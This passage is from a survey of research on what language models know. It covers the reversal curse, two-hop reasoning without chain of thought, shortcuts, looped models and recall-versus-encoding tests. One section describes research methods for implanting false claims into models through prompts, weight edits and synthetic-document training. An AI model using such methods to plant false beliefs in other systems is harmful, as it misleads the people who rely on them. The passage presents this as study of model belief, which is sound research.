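Someone with a list of all the names could find Uriah Hawthorne by checking how probable the model makes *Abyssal Melodies* after each one. A model that has to answer immediately can't do this search. It may be able to do something similar when the question lists the options, which would fit Calderon and colleagues' finding that reversed multiple-choice questions are no harder than direct ones.

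### Word order or meaning

Another possible explanation is that models don't understand inverse relations, so a model can learn that A is B's father without inferring that B is A's child. Most tests can't rule this out, because they swap the order of the entities and invert the relation at the same time.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tested inverting a relation separately from reversing the order of the names. They trained small models from scratch on text about invented families. For most families, the text stated each relationship from both sides, so the models could learn how "father" and "son" are related. For the test families, it stated only one side, such as "A is the father of B". The question "Who is the son of A?" then requires the inverse relation but keeps the trained order, because it gives A and asks for B. With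 suitable training, the models got more than 95% of these questions right. They did far worse when given B and asked for A, even though "Who is the father of B?" uses the same relation as the text.

Symmetric relations, such as friendship, showed a similar gap between the two orders. A misunderstood inverse can't explain this, because the inverse of "friend" is "friend". The gap nearly disappeared for people's jobs, which the training text gave in both orders ("chef is the job of A" and "A's job is chef"). These results come from small models and sentences built from templates, but they are good evidence that word order causes the gap, because the researchers knew exactly which sentences the models were trained on.

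Predicting from left to right doesn't cause the failure by itself, though. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, on facts about abstract entities. Each entity had a single internal code, which the model used both to read the entity and to predict it. The training data stated facts in both directions for some entities and in only one direction for others.

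These models learned to reverse the one-way facts. Their mean reciprocal rank was between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means the right answer always ranks first and 0.5 means it always ranks second. But when Wang and Sun gave each entity a two-part name, like a first name and a surname, and trained models to predict the names in the usual way, accuracy on the reversed facts was 0.0%.

They conjecture that an ordinary model forms one representation of an entity in its early layers when it reads the name, and another in its late layers when it is about to write the name, and that training doesn't connect the two. If so, what the model learns from sentences that start with Uriah Hawthorne's name isn't available when his name is the answer. They also find that entities with overlapping names interfere with each other during training. Both ideas fit the evidence about word order. The order determines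 which questions a model fails, and the split between representations may explain why learning in one direction doesn't spread to the other.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

Models have little trouble reversing a fact that is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 three worked examples, then put an invented fact in the prompt and asked about it in reverse. Every size of the model scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.7% in one of them. Lampinen and colleagues put all the training sentences into Gemini's prompt, and it answered nearly all the reversed questions correctly. The same model scored close to zero when it was fine-tuned on those sentences instead.

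Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, explain the difference with the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle". If the sentence is in the prompt and the question is who taught Aristotle, the model can use attention, the mechanism transformers have for drawing on earlier words, to find "Aristotle" and answer with the nearby "Plato". Training develops this ability because documents often state something one way and then restate it another way a few lines later. If the sentence appeared only in training, attention can't reach it, and the model has only the change to its weights, which made "Aristotle" more likely after "Plato taught".

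One test of reversal used 20,000 facts about 1,000 invented entities. The training data included the reversals of all but 200 of the facts, so the model saw roughly a thousand reversed examples of every relation. It could recall facts in the trained direction, and it could reverse a fact that was in its prompt. But when it had to reverse the remaining 200 from memory, it got almost none right.

The model performed much better when a retrieval system put the relevant training sentence back into the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones. The researchers made sure the right sentence was always included, which avoids the hardest part of retrieval. The method also depended on training documents that stated a fact in both directions. Without them, the model got only about 12% of the reversed questions right, so models have to learn to reverse a fact even when it is in the prompt.

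In the earlier Gemini study, fine-tuning alone did produce some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. A model trained on "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" can also associate eagles with birds through their wings. Some correct answers to reversed questions about real-world facts may therefore come from this kind of association.

These experiments make it hard to call the reversal curse a failure of logic. A model that can reverse "Plato taught Aristotle" in its prompt understands the relation well enough, but it can't start from Aristotle and find the fact in its weights.

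### Repairs

The simplest fix is to train the model on both orders, though this just teaches it the missing direction. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out what followed from the training sentences, including their reversals, and added the results to the fine-tuning data. Gemini then did about as well on the celebrity questions as it had with the facts in its prompt.

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a way to repair the reversal curse without stating any fact in reverse. They add seemingly useless sentences, such as "The name of Alice is Alice".

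A one-layer transformer trained only on facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob" provably gives Alice exactly the same score as every other wife when asked for Bob's wife. If the identity sentences are added to the training data, the model provably gives Alice a higher score than anyone else.

The identity sentences change which solution training reaches, even though they contain no information about who is married to whom. Many tables of weights would fit the training text. In this model, gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting weights, tends towards a table with a small nuclear norm (the sum of the table's singular values, a rough measure of its complexity).

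A simplified version with one couple shows why this helps. Let the columns stand for the person in the question and the rows for the answer, with Alice first and Bob second, and let $x$ be the weight from Bob to Alice. The tables without and with the identity sentences are

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&x\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&x\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The nuclear norm of the table on the left is $1+|x|$, which is smallest when $x=0$, so Bob has no link back to Alice. For the table on the right, it is $\sqrt{(1-x)^2+4}$ for $x\le 1$ and increases for $x>1$, so it is smallest when $x=1$. The simplest table that fits the fact and both identities therefore also links Bob to Alice. In the full model, the word "wife" in the question then favours Alice over Bob.

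The theorem assumes that the model represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites, so it presupposes an understanding of inverse relations. It also fixes the model's attention weight on each word.

This method works less well on real models. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion weights on 100 invented couples, and it answered about 50% of the reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none without the extra sentences. "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work, because the model learned to copy names and often answered "Bob" when asked for Bob's wife. The researchers had to write "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeat each fact six times. That sentence gives the model practice in going from a husband to a wife, without mentioning Bob. Accuracy also fell sharply with name length, from nearly 100% when the "names" were numbers one token long to 10%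 when they were three tokens long.

A more direct approach is to hide the first entity in a sentence and train the model to fill it in. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tried this with BERT, which can read the words on both sides of a gap, and with Gemma 3, which reads from left to right. They trained Gemma on each sentence with a gap in it, followed by the complete sentence. BERT then got 86.4% of the reversed questions about Berglund and colleagues' celebrities right, and Gemma got 45.0%. Both scored 0% when the researchers hid other words but never the first entity, so hiding words only helps if the model has to predict the first entity.

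Masked diffusion models train this way from the start, and generate text by filling in hidden words in any order. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two of them, along with three ordinary models, on facts stated in one direction. The table shows the models' accuracy, in per cent, on T-REx, a collection of facts about many kinds of entity, and on pairs of children and parents.

| Model | Training method | T-REx, trained direction | T-REx, reversed | Naming the child from the parent after training on the opposite |
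|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Filling gaps | 92.3 | 81.5 | 43.7 |
| Dream 7B | Filling gaps | 83.0 | 35.0 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Next token | 87.3 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Next token | 89.8 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Next token | 100.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Filling the gap in "___ composed *Abyssal Melodies*" strengthens the link from the title to the name, but the title comes after the gap in that sentence and before it in the reversed question, so the success of the gap-filling models needs more explanation than it usually gets. Jeon and colleagues show that the link can still work in a one-layer model, because most modern models use a word's position to decide how much attention to give it, not to change what the word contributes. In one small experiment, reversed accuracy was 43.1% with the most common way of encoding position, but 11.5% with an older method that mixes position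 into the word's representation.

### One fact or two

Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked inside the models they had repaired, to see whether both questions used a single stored fact. They recorded the models' internal activity at the point where the answer was due, and it differed greatly between a fact and its reverse. They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to some other fact. The classifier couldn't tell reversals from steps to unrelated facts in Gemma, and in BERT it mostly confused them with steps to other facts about the same entity. The researchers conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries.

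The distances are weaker evidence than they look. At that point the model is about to output the title in one case and the name in the other, so its activity should differ even if both answers come from the same entry. The classifier is a better test, but it could detect only linear patterns, as the paper acknowledges. Still, Jeon and colleagues' one-layer model supports the same conclusion. Its links from A to B and from B to A are two different weights, and training it to fill gaps trains both.

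If there are two entries, it's debatable whether the model knows one fact or two. Wang and Sun argue that such repairs sidestep the problem because the model still hasn't stored the fact as one piece. Davies's idea of tacit knowledge supports them, since it requires a single cause behind all the answers. But the two answers express a single proposition, and a person who has read the same thing in two places may well have two memories of it, though we wouldn't say they know two facts.

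The clearest practical difference would appear when the fact changes. Someone who hears that a company has replaced its chief executive can say who runs the company now, and which company that person runs. A model with two entries could update one without the other. Researchers could test for this by editing one direction in a repaired model and checking whether the other changes too. It doesn't seem to in ordinary models, since Berglund and colleagues report that Meng and colleagues' edits to facts worked in only one direction.

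Until somebody runs that test on repaired models, they are best described as having learned two links from one sentence. An unrepaired model that answers both questions about a well-known fact may also have learned two links, because it may have read the fact in both orders. Oji and colleagues' Persian experiment raised a similar doubt about models that answer in two languages.

### Whether people have the same trouble

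Human memory is directional too, and it would be odd to hold models to a standard that people don't meet. Most people can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, and nobody concludes that they don't know it. Berglund and colleagues cite several psychological studies in which people found it harder to recall material backwards. In one, Li and Lewandowsky found that changing the visual and spatial features of the material affected backward recall but not forward recall, which suggests that the two rely on different processes.

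Reversing a fact is more like recalling one word of a pair from the other than like reciting a list backwards, which requires keeping track of the order of many items. Solomon Asch and Sheldon Ebenholtz argued in 1962 that associations between two items are symmetrical, and in most later experiments, people recalled the first word of a pair from the second about as well as the second from the first.

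People can have trouble recalling the unfamiliar item in a pair. Learners of French, for example, often understand *grenouille* before they can recall it as the word for "frog". GPT-4 had the opposite difficulty, since it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name him when asked for her son. Most people who had learned that fact would probably find "Tom Cruise" the easier answer.

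The size of the effect is also very different in models and people. GPT-3's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 0.1% when the order was reversed, and Berglund and colleagues know of no effect so large in people. Someone who can't recall who composed a piece will often recognise the name, or at least rule out some wrong ones. The human studies give good reason not to take one failure to recall a fact in reverse as proof of ignorance, and it wouldn't be proof under any of the philosophical accounts of knowledge either. But the studies give much less support to the claim that a model knows a fact when it assigns the right name no higher probability than a random one.

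## Using a fact in further inference

A reversed question concerns only one fact, but people also combine facts. Someone who knows that Elvis Presley sang "Heartbreak Hotel" and that Presley was born in 1935 can infer that the singer of "Heartbreak Hotel" was born in 1935, even if they have never seen that written down.

This is a two-hop question, which requires two facts joined by a shared entity. That entity, Presley, is called the bridge entity, and the question describes it without naming it. If a model knows both facts and can draw the inference, it should answer correctly. This prediction relies on the restricted version of closure, which covers short and obvious steps like this one.

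### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues found that models often fail two-hop questions even when they get both facts right separately. They called this the compositionality gap. For two-hop question $i$, let $A_i$ and $B_i$ be 1 if the model correctly answers the two single-fact questions, and let $C_i$ be 1 if it correctly answers the two-hop question. Then

$$\text{gap}=\frac{\#\{i: A_i=B_i=1 \text{ and } C_i=0\}}{\#\{i: A_i=B_i=1\}}$$

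The tester asks who sang "Heartbreak Hotel", when Elvis Presley was born, and when the singer of "Heartbreak Hotel" was born. A model that answers Presley, 1935 and 1935 passes. If it answers Presley, 1935 and 1942, the item counts toward the gap. If it gets Presley's birth year wrong when asked directly, the tester leaves the item out, because the model was missing one of the facts.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, report results for Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four hops. The model failed 420 (41%) of the 1,029 two-hop questions for which it knew both facts. For three-hop and four-hop questions where it knew every fact, the failure rate was 59% in each case.

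Even a model that was perfect at inference would have some gap, because it might not recall each fact every time. Suppose a model that answers a single-fact question correctly has a 95% chance of recalling that fact again within a longer question. It then recalls both facts about 90% of the time ($0.95^2\approx0.90$), which leaves a gap of 10% without any failure of inference. To produce a gap of 41%, that chance would have to be as low as 77%. This is possible for a weak model, since GPT-4o lost almost a third of its correct answers to SimpleQA questions when Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions. Testers could measure the effect of unreliable recall by rewording the single-fact questions too, and counting only facts that the model gets right every time.

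The gap shrinks as models grow, but slowly. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, used four kinds of question, two about facts (such as the capital of the country that a park is in) and two about words or sums. The gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model, with a billion weights, to 39% for the largest, with 405 billion. The gap was no smaller at 405 billion weights than at 70 billion.

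### Shortcuts

A model that knows Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, and that the Boardwalk was in Manchester, can correctly infer that the gig was in Manchester. But asking for the city is a poor test of this inference. Oasis came from Manchester, so a model that had never heard of the Boardwalk could easily guess the right answer.

Guessing from the first entity in the question is one kind of shortcut. A model can also ignore that entity and give the most common answer to that type of question, or the conclusion may have appeared in its training text. These shortcuts produce right answers without combining the two facts, so they make the gap look smaller than it is. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still got some multi-hop questions right after researchers had removed the models' knowledge of the first fact.

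*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang and colleagues, introduces SOCRATES, a test built to exclude shortcuts. It leaves out questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training text, and questions that a model could guess. The results depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. Without writing out any steps, the best models joined 80% of the pairs of facts they knew when the bridge was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. An average over both would have hidden this difference, so a single figure for the gap is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports what kinds of bridge the questions used.

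Another approach is to join facts so unrelated that nobody is likely to have written about them together. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, does this in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026) ("CoT" means chain of thought, another name for thinking). One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Many texts give Tesla's age at death or list the elements, but hardly any connect the two. Each type of question also has many possible answers, so a model that always gave the most common one would score below 5%. Greenblatt also avoided bridges such as "the 17th US president", because that phrase is so familiar that it is almost another name for Andrew Johnson.

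Looking inside a model can also show whether it used the bridge. Khandelwal and Pavlick translated the internal activity of Llama 3 3B into words, layer by layer, for questions it had answered correctly. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite usually appeared partway through. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name usually didn't appear at all. The model seems to have gone directly from *Cape Fear* to 1942, for example, without first retrieving Martin Scorsese's name.

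A model that does this may know who directed *Cape Fear*, but its answer about the birth year isn't good evidence that it does. The method could have missed a representation of the director that doesn't translate into words, though a second method gave similar results.

### Training on invented facts

As with reversal, several groups have used invented facts to control what a model has read. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts about them. They trained a small eight-layer transformer on every fact and on 273,600 two-hop questions with their answers. These questions drew on 95% of the facts, so the model saw the remaining 2,000 facts only on their own.

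The researchers then tested two-hop questions that weren't in the training data. The model eventually answered all of them correctly if both facts had been used in other two-hop questions during training. Much later in training, it also improved on questions where only the second fact (Presley's birth year, in the earlier example) had been used that way. If the model had seen the second fact only on its own, its accuracy stayed near chance, even though it could recall both facts separately.

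Zhang and colleagues' explanation depends on the fact that each layer of a transformer can use only what the layers below it have produced. For the "Heartbreak Hotel" question, the lower layers would work out that the singer is Presley, and the upper layers would then have to find his birth year.

But when the model learns Presley's birth year as a single fact, the text gives his name, so the lower layers can retrieve 1935 and the upper layers only need to pass it on as the answer. The model therefore stores the fact in its lower layers. In a two-hop question, the model identifies Presley only after the lower layers have run, and the upper layers don't store his birth year. Training on another two-hop question that needs Presley's birth year stores it in the upper layers too.

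Several experiments support this account. With single facts, a simple linear formula could predict the top layer's activity from the fifth layer's almost perfectly, as you'd expect if the upper layers were just passing an answer along. The formula was much less accurate for two-hop questions. The researchers also trained the upper layers on the 2,000 facts that had appeared in training only on their own, using internal representations in place of words. Accuracy rose substantially on the two-hop questions that the model had been failing. This is the best evidence for the account, because the extra training included no two-hop questions.

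They also tried a looped model, which uses the same weights for its bottom four layers and its top four, so facts learned in the lower layers are also available in the upper ones. The looped model got 97% of the questions right when two-hop training had included only the first of the two facts needed, and 84% when it had included neither. On natural-language questions made from a database of real facts, it got 79% and 66% right.

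If Zhang and colleagues are right, an ordinary model has to learn a fact twice to use it in both places. Wang and Sun conjectured a similar problem with reversal, in which models represent an entity differently when reading its name than when about to write it.

Liu and colleagues dispute the idea that models generally work through a chain one link at a time. They examined GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE questions that the models had answered correctly. On four-hop questions, the final answer could appear in Llama's internal activity before the first intermediate answer, at about layer 4 on average compared with layer 6. They propose that the lower layers retrieve many related facts at once and the upper layers then select the relevant ones.

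They didn't find this reversed order in two-hop questions, so their results don't contradict Zhang and colleagues' account of those questions. An answer that appears before the bridge could also come from a shortcut, such as a direct association with the first entity. Liu and colleagues allow for this, comparing the early signal to intuition.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found the same kind of failure with ordinary sentences. They trained small models on short biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a closest friend and an enemy. The models got 97% of single facts right but only about 1% of two-hop questions, such as when somebody's closest friend was born. Increasing the model's size from 124 million to 774 million weights made no difference.

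The researchers then added two-hop statements about some of the people to the training text, in nine combinations of formats. For those people, accuracy on two-hop questions rose to as much as 78%. For everyone else, it stayed at 1% or 2% with every combination.

Statements that named the friend helped only when the training text also included statements that left the friend unnamed, such as "Zinedine's closest friend was born in May". Such a statement already gives the conclusion of a two-hop inference, so some of the improvement may have come from memory rather than inference. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations for particular people rather than a general way of combining facts.

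Real training text may prepare facts for inference better than these biographies do. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught existing language models pairs of invented facts. Without writing out the steps, the models could combine two facts from the same document but not two from separate documents. They could also combine an invented fact with one they had learned in their original training. A real fact usually appears in many contexts, some of which may have already made it usable in two-hop questions. Results from invented facts therefore probably understate what models can do with familiar ones.

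Models can also fail when both facts are in the prompt, so storage can't be the whole problem. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with up to 8 billion weights, most of them on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave the birth years of three people and, for each of three others, named someone in the first group born in the same year. The models had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Nearly every model scored close to the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three years. The largest transformers reached about 50%, but adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage.

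These models are small by current standards and hadn't been trained as assistants. Larger models do much better with facts in the prompt. When Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables of all the facts it needed and repeated the problem, it got every two-hop and three-hop question right without thinking.

### Recent models, with and without thinking

To test inference without thinking, researchers tell the model to answer immediately, and they discard any reply that includes reasoning. Under these conditions, newer models do better on Greenblatt's questions about unrelated facts. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. On three-hop questions, Gemini 3 Pro got 34%. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

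The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. These filler tokens contain no information about the question, but they let the model do more computation before it answers. Without them, Gemini's scores fell to 46% and 18%. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns thinking off, so Greenblatt used a workaround. He estimates a chance of slightly under 10% that hidden thinking greatly inflated its scores.

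Thinking nearly closes the gap. Without thinking, Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, so it got fewer than 31% of the two-hop questions right. With thinking, it got 96.8% of all the questions right, including the longer ones, and it knew 99.7% of the single facts. If it can also recall those facts without thinking, its gap on two-hop questions falls from at least 69% to under 5%. Khandelwal and Pavlick found a smaller improvement. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o, which doesn't think before answering, and 18% for o4-mini, which does.

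Most of the difficulty seems to arise because the model must look up one fact before it can look up the next. Greenblatt also asked for sums such as uranium's atomic number plus Euler's age at death, where a model can recall the two numbers in either order or at the same time. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of these sums right without thinking. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equaled a similar sum, it got only 7.3% right. It can easily name an element from its atomic number, so the trouble must be having to work out the number first. This fits Zhang and colleagues' account, in which the model reaches the bridge too late to use the facts stored in its lower layers.

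Newer models can follow longer chains. Rohan Subramani compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without...* One set of questions asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A city's airport is named after the inventor, and the questions describe the city in increasingly roundabout ways. The table shows the percentage of answers each model got right without thinking.

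| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The national capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The national capital farthest down the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

Subramani wrote only 24 questions and ran each of these four 20 or 50 times per model, so small differences such as 70% against 62% may be chance, but the drop from 100% to 20% is far too large to be chance. Someone who knew all the facts could work through the longest version in a minute or two. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports a separate test in which Astra scored 100% on lookup chains of up to ten hops, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5.

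The improvement may come from Astra's reuse of some of its layers, which Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes. Zhang and colleagues built a similar looped model, and Subramani suggests that looping gives Astra several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. OpenAI says it limited the looping, and attributes the improvement to Astra's greater general intelligence. The two models probably differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right. A fairer test would compare models with and without looping that were otherwise trained the same way.

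### Whether written steps count

When Opus 4.5 gets a two-hop question right only after writing out the steps, it's debatable whether it has used its knowledge of the facts or just looked them up one at a time.

One reason to count a model's written steps is that people answer such questions in steps too. If you ask someone which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death, they will first try to remember the age, and might say it aloud. We wouldn't conclude that they hadn't known Tesla's age until they said it. The model's written steps also come from its own weights, not from a document or a search engine. And Williamson, who says that deduction can extend knowledge, requires the deduction to be competent but not instant.

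The results with filler tokens support the same conclusion. Gemini 3 Pro answers more questions correctly when the prompt includes 300 added numbers unrelated to Tesla or the elements. Whether an immediate answer is correct therefore depends partly on how much computation the model gets, since the added numbers presumably don't change what it knows.

On the other hand, writing a step down changes the task. Once the model has written "Elvis Presley", it only has to answer an ordinary question about Presley's birth year, which the tester already knew it could do. Its success shows that it can split a question into parts and read its own writing. Someone with a good encyclopedia could answer the question the same way without ever having learned the facts.

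Thinking also helps only if the model notices that there is an inference to draw. A quiz question about "the singer of 'Heartbreak Hotel'" makes it obvious that the model must identify the singer, but ordinary requests often don't make the needed inference obvious. Suppose a cook knows that a guest is allergic to peanuts and that satay sauce contains them, but serves satay anyway. The cook would have put the two facts together if anyone had asked, but didn't do so when it mattered. A model that can combine facts only in writing could make the same mistake whenever it doesn't think to write down the ingredients.

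The case for counting written steps is stronger for the prediction about two-hop questions, which is that whoever knows two facts can reach an obvious consequence of them. A model that recalls both facts unaided and combines them has done so. The encyclopedia objection doesn't apply, because a reader who finds the facts in a book didn't have them beforehand. But the written steps must produce the answer, not just accompany it. A tester can check this by changing a step, for example from Presley to Chuck Berry, and seeing whether the answer changes to Berry's birth year.

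The example of the cook supports a separate requirement that the model should use the fact in tasks that don't point to it. Two-hop quizzes don't test this, with or without thinking.

### When a fact changes

If a model uses a fact to reach its conclusions, changing the fact in the model should change the conclusions too. In 2024, Roi Cohen and colleagues called these further changes ripple effects. In their example, if an edit adds the fact that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, the model's answer about Jack's siblings should include Lily-Rose Depp. They tested the main editing methods of the time on about 5,000 edits and found that none changed the related facts consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt gave the best results.

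Shortcuts may explain part of this failure. As Yang and colleagues point out, if a model has learned a conclusion separately from the facts behind it, editing one of those facts won't change the conclusion. A model that links *Cape Fear* directly to 1942 would still output 1942 after an edit that gave the film a different director.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply models come to believe a new claim. They used 24 false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F when the normal temperature is 350°F. Nobody can know something false, but a model can treat a false claim as it treats the facts it knows. The researchers compared three ways of implanting the claims in Llama 3.3 70B:

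- *Prompting*: they had another model write 20 persuasive prompts and used the most effective one.
- *Direct editing*: they changed selected weights with a recent method called AlphaEdit.
- *Training on synthetic documents*: they trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other texts that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The tests included tasks that didn't mention the claim, as the example of the cook requires. The researchers asked for a program to run a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Direct editing did poorly on such tasks. Prompting worked well, but the models often abandoned the claim when another model argued against it. Models trained on synthetic documents both used the claim and defended it, unless it was obviously false. One of these models had learned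 that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

These results are weaker evidence of inference than they seem. The documents came from detailed descriptions of a world in which the claim was true, including some of the claim's consequences. A model that recommends special safety rules for hot bakery ovens may have inferred them from the claim or read something similar in training.

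In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used a method that largely avoids this problem. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, and put the relevant claim in a marked part of the prompt before each document. They then put a claim there that the model had never read documents about. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source.

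On simple questions about new claims, the original model met this standard 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and to 86% after 10,000. Part of the increase reflects a change in how the model presents claims, because the original model often went along with a claim but nearly always said where it had come from. The results for questions about a claim's consequences are more informative. In causal questions and rough estimates, the trained model used a new claim nearly as often as models trained on 10,000 documents about that one claim, except when the claim concerned events after the model's original training.

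The trained model can't have memorised consequences from documents it never saw, so it must have worked many of them out. But the claim was in its prompt throughout, so this is evidence about using a fact in the prompt, not one stored in the weights. When a user asked if it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed, the model also gave up the claim more often than the models trained on documents about it.

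## Stored, recalled and recognised facts

A model may give a wrong answer because it never learned the fact, or because it learned the fact and couldn't produce it when asked. People often have the second problem. Someone who can't think of the name for a flat-bottomed Chinese boat may recognise "sampan" on hearing it. In early trials reported in *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon* (1966), Roger Brown and David McNeill asked people who were stuck on a word how many syllables it had and what letter it began with. They got the number of syllables right in 47% of cases and the first letter right in 51%. The 47% isn't impressive, since most words have only a few syllables, but nobody could guess half of all first letters by luck, so these people had kept the word in memory and could recall part of it.

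A model has encoded a fact if it can reproduce it in a context like the one where the fact appeared in training. Recalling a fact means producing the answer to a question, and recognising it means picking the answer from several options. A hint can make recall easier without giving the answer away. Psychologists who study people's feeling that they know something they can't recall have mostly tested it with recognition, but Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) note that a few studies gave the answer's first letter as a hint instead.

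People can also recall a fact without realising that they know it. In 1966, the philosopher Colin Radford described Jean, a student who is certain that he knows no English history. When someone asks him for dates, such as the year Queen Elizabeth died, he gets many right but feels he is guessing. Radford thought Jean knew that Elizabeth died in 1603 but did not believe it. David Armstrong replied that the case was too unclear to test a philosophical theory.

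Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, gave students a similar story. In the story, Kate has studied the date and recited it to a friend a few hours before her exam. She panics, decides she will have to guess, and writes "1603". Of 30 people asked whether Kate knew the date, 87% said yes. Of another 30 asked whether she believed it, 37% said yes. *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) reports four more studies that cast doubt on the assumption that knowledge requires belief.

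These surveys suggest that most people don't think knowledge requires confidence, though they can't settle what knowledge is. That finding supports the SimpleQA graders' practice of giving full marks to a right answer that expresses doubt. Kate differs from a lucky guesser because her answer came from studying. Jean's many other right answers are evidence that his did too, but a tester who asked him for only one date couldn't tell whether he had learned it or guessed.

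### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon and colleagues built their question set, WikiProfile, to find out whether models' errors come from missing facts or from failures to recall stored ones. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to find facts in Wikipedia that were hard to guess and unlikely to change, and to write questions about them. If a web search suggested that any question about a fact was unclear or had several right answers, they discarded the fact. They then checked by hand the 237 facts for which four strong models had all failed the same question, and removed 43, leaving 2,150 facts.

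One of these is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Like every other fact in the set, it has ten questions:

- Two test encoding. One is the opening of the band's Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name. The other gives the same passage and then asks who the bassist was.
- Four are closed-book questions. Two ask for the bassist and two ask for the band. In each pair, one question stays close to Wikipedia's wording and the other is conversational.
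- Four are multiple-choice versions of the closed-book questions, with four options each.

The researchers tested 13 models, from Gemma 3 with a billion weights to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Each model answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without, which produced about 4.5 million responses. Write $g(q)$ for the share of gradable responses to question $q$ that were right, $E$ for the two encoding prompts and $Q$ for the four closed-book questions. Then

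$$\text{encoded: } \max_{q\in E} g(q)>0.5\qquad\qquad \text{known: } \min_{q\in Q} g(q)>0.5$$

A model needs only one success to count as encoding a fact, but it must never fail if it is to count as knowing it. Calderon and colleagues judge encoding only from answers the model gives without thinking, so that it can't pass by working the answer out in writing.

A model that completes the passage with "Bobby Paterson" has encoded the fact. If it also answers all four closed-book questions correctly without thinking, its profile is direct recall. If it can name the bassist but says that Paterson formed Deacon Blue, it doesn't know the fact without thinking. If it then gets all four questions right after thinking, its profile is recall with thinking. If it still says Deacon Blue, its profile is recall failure.

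A model has an encoding failure if it names somebody else in response to both encoding prompts and can't answer all four questions correctly even with thinking. If it fails both prompts but answers all four questions correctly with thinking, Calderon and colleagues call this inference without encoding, though the model may have stored the fact in a way that the two prompts didn't detect. The table gives the percentage of facts with each profile.

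| Profile | Passes an encoding prompt | Answers all four questions | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 61.6 | 72.2 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 21.5 | 14.9 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 12.2 | 10.9 | 31.6 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 4.0 | 1.6 | 23.1 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

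GPT-5 had encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98%. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro 26%. With thinking, those failures fell to 12% and 11%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that when strong models make factual errors, they have usually encoded the fact but failed to recall it.

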